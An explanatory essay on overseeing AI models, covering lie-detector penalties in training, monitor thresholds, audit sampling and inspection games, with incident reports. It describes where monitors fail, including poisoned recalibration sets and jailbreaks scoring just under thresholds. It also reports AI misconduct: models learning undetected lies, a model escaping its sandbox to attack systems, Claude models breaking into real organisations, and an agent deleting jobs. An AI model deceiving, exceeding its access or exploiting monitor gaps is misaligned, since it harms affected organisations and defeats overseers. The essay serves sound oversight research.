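A strong penalty protects honesty only if the reference model is honest. Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, found evidence for this when they repeated the experiment on Llama models with 1 to 405 billion parameters and Qwen models with 0.6 to 32 billion. In most sets of runs, the strength of the reward model's preference for undetected lies and the reference model's existing rate of such lies were about equally good predictors of the trained model's undetected lies.

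The same β lets models of different sizes drift by different amounts, which would have made the sizes hard to compare. Hollinsworth and colleagues therefore used a controller, a program that adjusts β throughout training to keep the KL divergence near a target of 0.15. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, it chose these values:

| Detection rate | Median β | Lowest β | Highest β |
|---|---|---|---|
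| 58.5% | 0.13 | 0.05 | 7.76 |
| 69.5% | 0.19 | 0.05 | 0.36 |
| 79.8% | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.47 |
| 90.3% | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.35 |
| 98.3% | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.25 |

The medians, from 0.09 to 0.20, are close to the fixed 0.1 used in the earlier study. But with the worst detector, β at one point reached 7.76, about 155 times the controller's minimum. The run may have briefly needed a penalty that strong, or the controller may have raised β too far.

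Hollinsworth and colleagues also repeated the main Llama runs with a fixed β. The models then drifted from their reference by very different amounts, and they drifted further when the detection rate was lower, because undetected lies offered more reward for the same penalty. A β that keeps a model close to its reference with a good detector will therefore allow more drift if the detector turns out to be worse than expected. Yet the rates of undetected deception were very close to those under the controller, so within the range these runs covered, the exact amount of drift seems to have mattered less than the detector.

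In the follow-up, accurate detectors again led to more honest models, but the change was less sudden than in the 2025 experiment, so other developers can't rely on the tipping point near 75%. The follow-up also used only one KL target, so the evidence that β itself can turn a mostly honest model into a mostly deceptive one still comes from the 2025 experiment.

Larger models told fewer undetected lies. With a detection rate of 99% in training, undetected lies made up 34% of answers from the smallest Llama model and 14% from the largest. These shares could be so high despite the 99% detection rate because Hollinsworth and colleagues compared runs using one fixed, demanding threshold and counted any lie that scored below it as undetected. The decline with model size was reliable for Llama at detection rates of 80% and above. For Qwen it was clear at 90% and 99% but not at 70% or below. Part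 of the improvement came from how often the models lied before training, which was in around 80% of answers for the smallest models and under 20% for the largest.

The detector's accuracy depended heavily on where its training data came from. At a 90% detection rate, detectors trained on DolusChat itself wrongly flagged 0.3% of truthful Llama answers and 1.9% of truthful Qwen answers. Hollinsworth and colleagues also trained detectors on other collections of true and false statements. At the same detection rate, these flagged between 3.7% and 14% of truthful answers for Llama, and between 43% and 67% for Qwen. A developer with a fixed checking budget could not check that many false alarms and would have to raise the threshold. This would lower the detection rate, possibly into the range where β determines the outcome.

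One variant avoids the cost of expert checks by rejecting every flagged answer outright. In the follow-up, when detection rates were high, this variant produced about as little undetected deception as the full method, even with a detector that wrongly flagged about half of truthful answers.

### What the experiments can show about real deception

With DolusChat, researchers can change one setting at a time and count the resulting lies. But the truth is always in the conversation, so a monitor that read the text would spot the lies more easily than a detector working from activations. Hollinsworth and colleagues call the setup "somewhat contrived". The labellers' preference for undetected lies is also an assumption, and a different preference would move the point at which the model switches between honesty and evasion.

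It is also unclear what kind of deception the models learned. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) defines strategic deception as systematically trying to create a false belief to achieve something, and contrasts it with learned responses. A dog may whine at the door because whining has got it into the garden before, regardless of what its owner believes. A model trained on DolusChat may have learned a response of this kind, or it may be playing a role in the invented scenario. Users would get false answers either way, but a detector that works on learned responses might fail on a model that plans its lies.

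The experiments also don't show how a strong penalty affects the usefulness of answers, because DolusChat measures only whether an answer is true. A high value in the β sweep could therefore only look good, even if it would have stopped the model from learning anything worthwhile. Cundy and Gleave question whether the penalties they used would be practical for the largest models.

The most worrying result concerns lies the models told without being instructed to. Hollinsworth and colleagues had some of the Llama models write their own truthful and deceptive answers, usually by telling them to deceive. A small share of the lies were uninstructed, and the detector flagged only 9% of these for the 8-billion-parameter model and 2% for the 70-billion-parameter one. At those rates, lying would earn at least 1.7 points on average under the experiment's scoring, compared with 1 for the truth, so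 training would reward lying even if the model never learned to evade the detector. Hollinsworth and colleagues do not consider this strong evidence that the detector is broken, because the missed lies were subtle and several disclosed the awkward fact almost as plainly as the truthful answer did. But a detection rate measured on instructed lies may greatly overstate how many spontaneous ones the detector will catch, and a developer who relied on it could set β much too low.

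## How is a monitor's alarm threshold chosen, and why does it stop fitting?

The lie detector in Cundy and Gleave's experiments caught 68% of lies at one threshold and 91% at another, and that difference determined how much β mattered. Anyone who runs a monitor must also choose a threshold. Harmful items usually score higher than harmless ones, but the two groups overlap, because a crime novelist's question about poisons can score higher than a poisoner's. On a chart, the scores form two overlapping humps, and the threshold is a vertical line through them. The share of the harmful hump to the right of the line is the detection rate, and the share of the harmless hump to the right is the false-alarm rate. Moving the line changes both rates but not the overlap, which only a better monitor can reduce.

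### Two rules for placing the line

Under the simpler rule, the operator chooses a false-alarm budget, which is the largest share of harmless items they will accept being flagged, and sets the lowest threshold that stays within it. This gives the highest detection rate the budget allows.

Suppose a service handles 10 million exchanges a day, 100 of them harmful. With a false-alarm budget of 0.1%, its monitor catches 90% of the harmful ones, so reviewers receive 90 true alarms among about 10,000 false ones. Whether this is worth their time depends on how much harm a missed case would cause, which the budget rule doesn't take into account.

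The other rule minimises the expected cost of both kinds of error. It uses the likelihood ratio of a score, L, which is how many times more common the score is among harmful items than among harmless ones. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an item is harmful are L × p/(1−p), where p is the base rate. Flagging is worthwhile when those odds, multiplied by the cost of a miss, exceed the cost of a false alarm. So the operator should flag an item when

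L > (1−p)/p × (cost of a false alarm)/(cost of a miss)

Suppose a miss is 10,000 times as bad as a false alarm. If 100 of 10 million exchanges are harmful, p is 1 in 100,000 and the best threshold is a likelihood ratio of about 10. If p rises to 1 in 1,000, the best threshold falls to about 0.1, and the operator should flag even some items whose scores are several times more common in harmless traffic than in harmful traffic.

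The table quantifies the difference by giving the daily loss at three alarm thresholds, where one false alarm counts as a loss of 1. It assumes that both score distributions are bell curves of equal width, far enough apart to give 90% detection at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%.

| Cut | False-alarm rate | Detection rate | Cost with 100 harmful exchanges | Cost with 10,000 harmful exchanges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
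| Budget of 0.1% | 0.1% | 90% | 110,000 | 10 million |
| Likelihood ratio of 10 | 0.33% | 95.1% | 82,000 | 4.9 million |
| Likelihood ratio of 0.1 | 4.9% | 99.7% | 489,000 | 819,000 |

A threshold that is ideal at one of these base rates leads to six times the minimum cost at the other. The cost rule also has a weakness, because it assigns the same cost to every false alarm. With the threshold at a likelihood ratio of 0.1, the monitor raises about 485,000 false alarms a day, and once reviewers are overloaded, each extra one also takes attention away from real cases.

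Google DeepMind used a version of the cost rule in work that informed the safeguards on its Gemini models. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's activations, to spot requests for help with cyberattacks. They chose each threshold by minimising a weighted sum of error rates on validation data, with a weight of 50 on false alarms in ordinary traffic and 5 on missed attacks. These weights correspond to a likelihood ratio of 10 in the formula. That ratio suits a service where a miss is 10,000 times as bad as a false alarm and the base rate is 1 in 100,000, or one where a miss is 100 times as bad and the base rate is 1 in 1,000. Because the weights combine the base rate with the relative harm of the two errors, they go out of date when either changes.

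The same two quantities can also change which monitor is the best choice. *Safety-Flag* (2026) ranked content moderators by expected cost, and Qwen2.5-32B had the lowest in most conditions. The smaller OLMo-2-7B ranked first when harmful content was rare, at 5% or less, and Gemma-2-9B ranked first only when harmful content was common and missing it carried a high cost.

If a monitor's score were a reliable probability of harm, the operator could skip the likelihood ratios and flag anything above 1 in 10,001. Guard models, which are language models trained to classify unsafe text, produce scores that look like probabilities but are often unreliable. In *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), Qwen3Guard and WildGuard were among the most accurate classifiers, but their confidence was less reliable than that of a less conventional guard. *CorrectGuard* (2026) used other models to estimate the chance that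 a guard's decision was right. On unfamiliar datasets, even the best pairing had an average gap of about 20 percentage points between confidence and accuracy. A guard's scores would have to be far more accurate than that to distinguish a 1 in 10,000 risk from a 1 in 100 risk.

Some guards have thresholds that can barely be adjusted. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) examined a guard that reasons before giving its verdict, and 99.8% of the guard's scores were at zero or one. When false alarms were limited to 1%, it kept only about a tenth of its detection rate. A guard trained to output just the label had well-spread scores, with an average calibration error of 4.3%.

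### Why a high AUROC does not validate an alarm

Researchers usually summarize a monitor's performance by its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful item scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Random guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect monitor gets 1. The AUROC is also the monitor's average detection rate across all false-alarm rates from 0 to 100%, but an operator who allows a false-alarm rate of at most 1% will never use the other 99% of that range.

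Gao measured how much this matters by fixing thresholds on one set of examples and testing them on another. Monitors that combined activations with features of the text reached an AUROC of 0.957 at recognising high-stakes inputs and 0.935 at predicting refusals. With thresholds set for a 5% budget, they caught 64% of the high-stakes inputs and 72% of the refusals, much less than the AUROCs alone would suggest. The activations did help, since a monitor using only the text caught 38% of the high-stakes inputs.

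The results on agents were worse. Gao used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent finds an attacker's instruction in a tool's output. Before the agent acts, the monitor has to predict whether the agent will obey. Gao ran each case ten times, as a system that retries failed tasks might. One monitor had an AUROC of 0.92 on individual attempts, but at its 5% threshold it detected none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed the attacker at least once.

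Three other monitors, with thresholds meant to give false alarms in at most 10% of cases, gave them in 19% to 20%. Gao calculates that if the calibration and test cases had come from the same distribution, the monitor that used only activations would have had a 0.17% chance of giving so many false alarms. The likely cause is therefore a difference between the two sets of tasks, even though both came from the same benchmark. The test covered one small model and 38 harmful cases, two fewer than Gao had planned, so it is weak evidence of how often such monitors fail in general.

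False alarms can also be concentrated in one group of tasks. In the AgentDojo test, the text-based monitor raised two false alarms in 75 cases at its 5% threshold, a rate of 2.67%. Both were in tasks that used the messaging program Slack, where the rate was 14.29%. Two alarms are too few to estimate Slack's true rate, but an operator who looked only at the overall rate could miss a group whose work the monitor keeps interrupting. The operator could require every group to stay within the false-alarm budget, but would then need enough labelled examples from each group.

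Choosing monitors by AUROC can select the worse alarm. When Gao retrained the refusal monitor to concentrate on false-alarm rates below 10%, its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the 10% limit it caught 81% of cases instead of 78%, with fewer false alarms. This result was exploratory, and a similar attempt at 5% cut detection from 72% to 57%.

A detector can rank attacks above harmless prompts well and still miss most of them if many attacks score just below the threshold. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, tested a detector called MTK on twelve families of jailbreaks, one of which attaches a standard template and suffix to a harmful request. On Llama-2, MTK had an AUROC of 0.942 for this family but caught only 11% of its prompts at a false-alarm rate of 5.4%. At 7.6%, it caught all of them. A small change in the threshold, which does not affect the AUROC,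 therefore determines whether an attacker using this family usually evades MTK or never does.

### How many safe examples a threshold needs

An operator with a false-alarm budget can place the line using harmless examples alone, but a small set may be unrepresentative by luck. Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026), in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, give a bound on the damage. Suppose the operator sets the threshold to flag a share q of m independent safe examples. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true false-alarm rate is at most

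q + √( ln(2/δ) / (2m) )

For 1,000 examples and 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), the square root is 0.043, a margin of 4.3 percentage points. A threshold that flags four of the 1,000, or 0.4%, therefore has a guaranteed false-alarm rate of at most 4.7%. Cutting the margin to one point takes 18,445 examples, and to a tenth of a point about 1.84 million.

That bound is loose at the extremes because it covers every possible threshold at once. Gao's method, which gave the minimum of 59 examples for a 5% budget, uses the highest scores directly. If the true false-alarm rate were 1% or more, the chance of seeing four or fewer alarms in 1,000 safe examples would be under 3%. The same data therefore support a bound of 1% for the same threshold, instead of 4.7%. An operator who relied on the looser formula would either collect far more data than necessary or raise the threshold unnecessarily and miss attacks.

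With only the minimum of 59 safe examples, the threshold has to be the highest score among them. A single unusually high score can therefore push the threshold far above the scores of most harmful items, which the monitor then misses. With more examples, the operator can ignore a few such scores and lower the threshold.

Many monitors check an answer repeatedly while the model is still writing it, and each check is another chance for a false alarm. Schirmer and colleagues therefore define two risks over the whole answer. The false-alarm risk is the probability that a safe answer sets off the alarm at any step, and the missed-detection risk is the probability that an unsafe answer never does. Their monitor scores safety and raises an alarm the first time the score falls below the threshold. For each safe answer in the calibration data, only the lowest score matters, because the answer sets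 off an alarm only if that score is below the threshold.

They offer two ways to choose the threshold from these lowest scores. One controls the risk on average over possible calibration sets. If k of the n safe answers would set off an alarm, it requires

(k + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ ε

where ε is the budget. With 100 safe answers and a budget of 5%, up to four may trigger. The stricter way keeps the risk within budget for all but a small share of calibration sets, so that an unlucky draw is unlikely to matter. With the same 100 answers and 95% confidence, Gao's calculation allows only one to trigger. The price of the stronger promise is a less sensitive alarm.

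Schirmer and colleagues tested both on mathematical reasoning, where the monitor had to detect wrong solutions by Claude Haiku 4.5 and a much weaker Mistral model. False alarms stayed within the set limit. Detection was about as good as with a more complicated method that trains a separate estimator for each step, and the alarm came earlier, after about half the solution. On harmful conversations, the quality of the score mattered more than how the threshold was set. A classifier trained for the task detected nearly all of them, while Llama Guard, a general-purpose guard model, detected less than 80%.

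Using a simpler score also meant catching fewer errors. With the false-alarm rate limited to about 30%, a dedicated checker caught over 90% of Mistral's wrong solutions, but the model's own word-by-word confidence caught only around half.

The same procedure can cap the rate of missed detections instead, if the operator has labelled examples of harm. The false-alarm rate then depends on the monitor's quality, and in the mathematics test a low miss rate came with a high false-alarm rate. No threshold can guarantee low rates of both errors when the monitor's scores for harmful and harmless cases overlap too much.

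### When the inputs change

These guarantees hold only if the calibration examples resemble the traffic in deployment. Tehabsim and colleagues set thresholds to flag 5% of prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions, then applied them to ToxicChat, a set of real users' messages. The detector MTK flagged 11.6% to 27.2% of the harmless messages, depending on which of four language models it was monitoring. The researchers set each threshold using only 200 Dolly prompts, but chance variation in a sample that size would explain rates only up to about 9%. On real messages from WildChat, 19 of the 20 combinations of detector and model exceeded the 5% target.

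Resetting the thresholds using real messages brought false alarms back to about 5%, but MTK's average detection rate on Llama-2 then dropped from 96.5% to 57%. A developer who tested only on Dolly could truthfully report 5% false alarms and 96.5% detection, though no threshold achieves both on real traffic. When false alarms were limited to 1%, none of the detectors that read a model's internals averaged more than 42% detection on any model. The attackers in these tests were not trying to evade the detectors.

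A threshold strict enough to prevent false alarms during calibration can miss most harmful cases and still raise many false alarms in deployment. In *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026), a guardrail that compares texts for similarity raised no alarms on 192 harmless calibration replies from each of two models. On new request templates and source formats, it flagged 15 of 192 harmless replies from one model and 69 of 192 from the other. The higher threshold also cut detection for the first model from 11 of 19 harmful cases to 1.

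A threshold can stop working simply because prompts get longer. Kramár and colleagues set thresholds on short prompts and tested them on prompts that averaged more than 900,000 tokens, mostly computer code. A probe that averaged its scores over the whole prompt missed 14% of short attacks and 99% of long ones, because the harmless code lowered the average. A probe that added up the highest scores anywhere in the prompt caught every long attack but flagged 82% of harmless long prompts, compared with about 1% of harmless short ones, because in so many tokens something almost always scored highly.

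Kramár and colleagues' preferred design averages over windows of ten tokens and takes the highest result. It flagged 1.2% of harmless long prompts and missed 3% of long attacks, but it missed 26% of attacks spread over several turns and 42% of attacks that another model had rewritten as stories. They also tried using two thresholds. The probe's result stands when its score is very low or very high, and a larger model classifies the cases in between. Sending about 8% of cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error rate than using either the probe or Flash alone, although the uncertainties were wide. The exact position of each threshold matters less with this design, because a borderline score goes to the larger model instead of directly triggering an alarm.

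Thresholds can also turn out stricter than necessary. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) describe a probe for Reflection AI's Beam model in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*. They calibrated it on whole sessions, since one false alarm can interrupt an otherwise harmless session, and aimed to flag at most 5% of difficult but harmless ones. In testing, the probe caught 93.1% of harmful passages and flagged 5.44% of harmless sessions, close to the target. On 3,217 ordinary coding sessions, the same threshold flagged only 0.56%. A service used mainly by ordinary programmers could therefore lower the threshold and might catch more attacks, but a service for security professionals could not, because their legitimate work looks more like the calibration data.

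### When the model changes

A monitor that reads a model's activations can go wrong even if the users and their questions stay the same. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) set probes to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then updated the underlying model without changing the probes or thresholds. The false-alarm rate at least doubled in 10 of 18 comparisons. The largest rise, from 1.01% to 15.12%, came when the instruction-following version of Mistral-7B replaced the base model. The probe's AUROC fell by less than 0.006.

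AUROC did not reveal the problem because it depends only on the order of the scores. If an update raises every score by the same amount, the order stays the same, but more harmful and harmless items cross the fixed threshold. If the scores of harmless items follow a bell curve, a shift of 1.3 standard deviations raises the false-alarm rate from 1% to 15%. Real updates also changed the spread of the scores. In a pre-registered test, a simple calculation from the new average and spread predicted the change in false alarms to within a factor of 1.5 in about 90% of cases.

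One update, from version 0.1 to 0.2 of Mistral-7B-Instruct, moved the scores the other way. False alarms fell to about a twentieth of their previous rate, but detection also halved, from 74% to 37%. An operator who judged the monitor by users' complaints about false alarms would have thought it had improved.

Failures occurred in 8 of 9 comparisons in the first group of updates and 3 of 9 in the second. The first group mostly turned base models into chat models, while the second was mainly later releases and further training of chat models. The two groups also used different input formats, so the experiment does not show which difference mattered.

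An operator can check for this kind of failure with little work by keeping the harmless prompts used to set the original threshold, running them through the new model, and counting how many now raise an alarm. Across 156 combinations of update and network layer, this check caught about 94% of the cases where the false-alarm rate had doubled or halved, while a rule based on AUROC caught about 2%. Resetting the threshold on those prompts restored the intended false-alarm rate, but an attacker who can add harmful prompts to the stored set can make the reset monitor miss harmful prompts. When Shire and Kim replaced 1% of the set with high-scoring harmful prompts, the reset monitor caught less than 2% of harmful prompts.

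### When reviewers overrule the monitor

A correct alarm doesn't help if the person reviewing it decides it is false. Anthropic disclosed cases of this in its own training process in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The company trains its models in many environments, each with a task and a way of scoring the result, and some of them reward cheating. Automated monitors flag suspicious environments, and people decide what to do about them. In some cases, reviewers dismissed correct flags as false positives, and the flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have.

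By spring 2026 Anthropic was producing environments faster than it could vet them, and in April it froze all changes to them for about a month. During the freeze it flagged more than 10% of the environments in use, for faults ranging from cheating to broken tasks, and reinstated them only after repairs.

To learn how such environments can affect a model, Anthropic trained one on 80 environments that earlier models had exploited or that reviewers had found exploitable. In simulations, that model broke out of its sandbox and attacked other systems to get a higher score. Anthropic's production models did not misbehave to the same degree, but the company suspects that the flaws it failed to remove contributed to incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Wrongly dismissing a monitor's flag can therefore do as much harm as the monitor missing the flaw.

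When reviewers wrongly dismiss correct flags, the system catches fewer harmful items, just as it would with a higher threshold. If a monitor catches 90% of harmful items and reviewers dismiss a fifth of its correct flags, the whole system catches 72%. These mistakes are easy to overlook when harmful items are rare. With 90 true alarms among 10,000 false ones, a reviewer who dismissed every alarm would be right 99% of the time.

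Anthropic is tightening its criteria for dismissing a flag. Until reviewers' decisions are reliable, they are poor evidence for setting the threshold. Every wrongly dismissed flag is recorded as a false alarm, which makes the monitor look less precise than it is and gives the team a reason to raise the threshold further. Adjusting the threshold automatically based on reviewers' decisions would repeat this error. If a second person checked a random sample of the dismissed flags, the team could estimate how many of those flags were correct.

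## What share of a model's activity has to be audited?

An alarm threshold matters only for the activity that a monitor reads. The right share to audit depends mainly on how many bad items there are and whether anyone is trying to get them past the auditor.

### The chance of sampling a bad item

Suppose an auditor selects each item independently with probability s. Any one bad item escapes selection with probability 1 − s, so k bad items all escape with probability (1 − s)^k. The chance that the sample includes at least one of them is

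1 − (1 − s)^k

If 0.2% of items are audited at random, the chance of auditing at least one of three bad items is about 0.6%. Reaching a 95% chance takes 1,497 bad items at that rate, but only 11 at a rate of 25%. For a low audit rate s, the number needed is close to 3/s, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

Anthropic has used both rates on its own staff's work with Claude. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers its offline monitoring, in which AI models read transcripts after the event. Two commentaries, ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) and thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, list the rates for different kinds of internal traffic. The last two columns show the formula's results for those rates.

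| Internal traffic | What the monitor reads | Sampling rate | Chance of sampling at least one of three bad items | Bad items needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs with extended reasoning, from the most common agent software | Output only | 100% | 100% | 1 |
| Tool calls that might have a serious effect, from the most common coding agents | Prompt and output | 25% | 58% | 11 |
| Other outputs with extended reasoning and signs of tool use | Output only | 5% | 14% | 59 |
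| Other traffic with signs of tool use | Prompt and output | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1,497 |
| Remaining traffic, covered inconsistently | Prompt and output | 0.02% | 0.06% | 14,978 |

The low rates somewhat understate the coverage, because the monitor that reads prompts also checks whatever the output-only monitor flags. According to ai.rud.is, roughly half of agent text reaches this fuller check. The rates describe the system in mid-July 2026, and Anthropic has since extended offline monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier agents.

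As with false-alarm rates, the definition of an item matters. The rates seem to apply to single exchanges, and an agent's task can run to hundreds or thousands of them. At a 0.2% rate, the chance of picking at least one exchange from a task of 1,000 is 86%. If only ten of the exchanges show any harm, the chance of picking at least one of those is 2%. But an agent's prompt usually includes a record of its earlier steps, so a single late exchange can reveal a lot to a monitor that reads prompts.

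### What a clean sample rules out

Even when an audit finds nothing wrong, some of the items it didn't check may be bad. If a share p of all items is bad, the chance that n random items are all clean is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives approximately 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 1,000 clean items, the auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.3% of all items are bad. On a service with ten million exchanges a day, that limit is 30,000 bad exchanges a day. Lowering the limit to one in a million takes about three million clean items.

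The rule works only for random samples. Each week, Anthropic's researchers read about 50 trajectories, which are records of an agent's steps through a task. The monitoring system picks the ones that look most concerning. Finding ten harmful trajectories among the 50 would therefore not mean that a fifth of all agent work is harmful, and finding none would be reassuring about the rest only to the extent that the system ranks trajectories well.

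### Sampling by risk group

Auditors use several rates to concentrate on the activity most likely to do harm. Suppose a company's agents carry out a million actions a week, ten of them bad, and the company can do 10,000 audits. At a uniform rate of 1%, it has a 9.6% chance of auditing at least one bad action. Now suppose 20,000 of the actions change important systems, and eight of the ten bad ones are in this group. If the company does 8,000 of its audits on this group and 2,000 on the rest, its chance rises to 98%.

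The gain depends on sorting the actions correctly. If the company had put all ten bad actions in the low-risk group, its chance of catching any of them would be only 2%, worse than with the uniform rate. The remaining 2,000 audits are therefore worth keeping even if they rarely find anything, because they are the only check on the sorting.

Different rates also complicate the counting. To estimate the total number of bad items, the auditor has to multiply each find by 1/s, where s is the sampling rate. One bad item found at a 25% rate stands for about four, and one found at 0.2% stands for about 500. An estimate from a single find is very rough. At a 0.2% rate, one find is compatible with anything from about 13 bad items to about 2,800. Still, a team that treats that one find as an isolated case has probably underestimated the number of bad items by a factor of hundreds.

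### Reviewers who miss things

Sampling a bad item helps only if the reviewer recognises it. If the reviewer recognises a share d of the bad items, s × d replaces s in the formula. At a 25% sampling rate, it takes 23 bad items, instead of 11, for a reviewer who recognises half of them to have a 95% chance of catching one. The rule of three likewise becomes 3/(n × d) instead of 3/n.

Some systems, such as Anthropic's, add a second automated stage that removes common kinds of false alarm and summarises the rest for the researchers. According to thezvi, this stage cut false alarms by a factor of about 185, but in two cases it also lost most of the true alarms. If the 50 weekly trajectories are mostly false alarms, the researchers would have to review about 9,000 a week without this stage, so some filter is unavoidable.

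The share of bad items that reach a person is the product of the rates at each stage. Suppose 25% of items are sampled, the monitor catches 90% of the bad items it reads, and the filter keeps 40% of those. Then only 9% of bad items reach a person, and it takes 32 bad items to give a 95% chance that at least one does.

This calculation assumes that the filter loses bad items at random. thezvi thinks random losses are probably tolerable, since enough bad items would still get through to reveal a recurring problem, but worries more about losses that follow a pattern. If a filter always discards one kind of harm, no examples of it will get through, however many there are.

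A staff member of METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring system and found several new vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic has since fixed. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) later reviewed Anthropic's risk assessment for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, but they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could not measure how much the monitors miss.

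### Auditing to deter

The analysis so far assumes that the sampling rate doesn't affect the number of bad items. This assumption fits random errors, such as a coding agent that occasionally deletes the wrong file. The agent will keep making the mistake, so even a low rate will eventually catch an example. But a person who intends harm may act only once, and may consider the odds of getting caught before deciding whether to act.

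Game theorists call this situation an inspection game. Melvin Dresher, a mathematician at the RAND Corporation, analysed an early version in 1962 with arms-control treaties in mind. Rudolf Avenhaus and others later developed the theory for nuclear safeguards, where inspectors check that nobody has diverted nuclear material.

Take a contractor who has access to a powerful model. Misusing it unnoticed is worth 1 to the contractor, and getting caught costs 9. If the company audits a share s of sessions and an audit always reveals misuse, then misuse earns the contractor an average of

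(1 − s) × 1 − s × 9

This is positive whenever s is below 10%. In general, the expected gain from misuse falls to zero at an audit rate of g/(g + b), where g is the gain from unnoticed misuse and b is the loss from getting caught. If an audit costs the company 1 and catching misuse prevents harm worth 100, an audit is worthwhile only if more than 1% of sessions involve misuse.

When each side responds to the other, the only stable outcome is for the company to audit 10% of sessions and for the contractor to misuse the model in 1%. If the company audited less, the contractor would gain by misusing the model every time. If the contractor misused the model less, the company would save money by dropping the audits. The stable audit rate depends only on the contractor's gains and losses, so if the harm from each misuse rose from 100 to 1,000, the company would still audit 10% of sessions, and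 misuse would fall to 0.1%.

The company can lose much less by committing to an audit rate in advance, an advantage that Michael Maschler analysed in 1966. If the contractor knows that the company will audit 11% of sessions whatever happens, misuse is never worthwhile for the contractor, and the company spends 0.11 per session. Without the commitment, the company loses an average of 1.00 per session, made up of 0.10 spent on audits and 0.90 in harm from misuse that it did not audit. The contractor has to believe the commitment, though, and a company that finds no misuse for months will be tempted to cut its audit budget.

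The required audit rate is higher when the reviewer misses some misuse. If an audit reveals misuse only half the time, the company has to audit more than 20% of sessions. Lower rates also require more severe penalties. With a perfect reviewer and 25% of sessions audited, misuse stops paying once the loss from getting caught exceeds three times the gain. If only 0.2% are audited, the loss has to exceed 499 times the gain. A rate that is adequate for finding a common bug may therefore be too low to deter misuse.

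Dresher's own problem was about timing. Suppose an inspector has one inspection to use over two days, and the other side can cheat once and can see whether the inspector comes on the first day. The inspector scores 1 for catching a cheat, −1 for missing one and 0 if nobody cheats. The inspector's best plan is to inspect on the first day with probability 1/3 and otherwise on the second. If the other side cheats on the first day, the inspector averages 1/3 − 2/3, or −1/3. If the other side waits, the average is the same, because a third of the time the inspection has already been used and the other side cheats freely, and the rest of the time it expects an inspection and doesn't cheat.

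If the cheat could not see whether the inspection had happened, the inspector could choose either day with equal probability and average zero instead of −1/3. An auditor therefore gains by announcing the overall rate but not which items it has picked.

People who misuse a model can weigh the odds of getting caught, but it is less clear that current models do. When Claude models broke into real computer systems during tests, Anthropic found no attempt to hide the evidence or evade oversight. Behaviour like that is closer to a random error than to a calculated risk, even if the harm is serious. It is also unclear what a model would consider a loss if it were caught.

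Anthropic argues that it would catch a dangerous model in time because, as thezvi summarises it, the model would have to consider causing serious harm so often before succeeding that the monitors would notice at least once. In the formula, this means that k is large. thezvi is sceptical, partly because serious misalignment might look much like the milder misbehaviour that companies already see and tolerate. He also argues that every output should have some random chance of an audit, however harmless it seems. The inspection game supports this, because raising the audit rate everywhere else does not help against an opponent who can work out which activity is never audited.

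### A channel with no alarms

An audit rate can also be zero by accident. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's classifiers for biological weapons did not run on its human feedback platforms, where people hired through outside vendors converse with models and rate their answers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, citing the August report, says that about 50,000 people produced about 133 million exchanges in that time, and that a software flag meant only for internal use had turned off the blocking. The flag had also turned off the logging of anything the classifiers would have caught, so reviewers received no alarms.

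Anthropic still had the raw transcripts, so it could audit them late. It ran Claude Sonnet 5, instructed to flag harmful biological content, over every human message from the period, and this identified 1,197 high-risk transcripts. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. Staff read the remaining 62 and 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a few conversations were potentially useful for both legitimate and harmful work.

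Even if 30 of 378 transcripts are clean, there could still, with 95% confidence, be up to about 34 bad ones among those that nobody read. A bigger uncertainty is how much Sonnet 5 failed to flag. It read 100% of the messages, but the clean result is only as reliable as its detection rate. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. It also says that the discovery makes other, similar gaps more likely, and it has raised its assessment of the risk its models posed in February from "very low" to "low".

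The red-teamers might have exposed the problem much sooner, because they were sending harmful requests through a channel that was supposed to have classifiers, and the requests raised no alarms. An operator can routinely check for this by sending known test cases through every channel and confirming that each one raises an alarm.

In a smaller incident, an Anthropic employee whose AI use wasn't covered by the monitoring gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. One of the agents it started then deleted a large number of jobs, which is how people found out. ai.rud.is reports that Anthropic thinks the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but can't confirm this without a monitoring record.

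### Searching the transcripts afterwards

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from an isolated test environment and reached the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two days later, Anthropic began searching the transcripts of its own cybersecurity tests, and by the next day it had found three incidents. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during exercises that were supposed to be simulations. According to their prompts, the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had given them access. The earliest incident dated from April, and neither of the two organisations that Anthropic had managed to contact had noticed anything.

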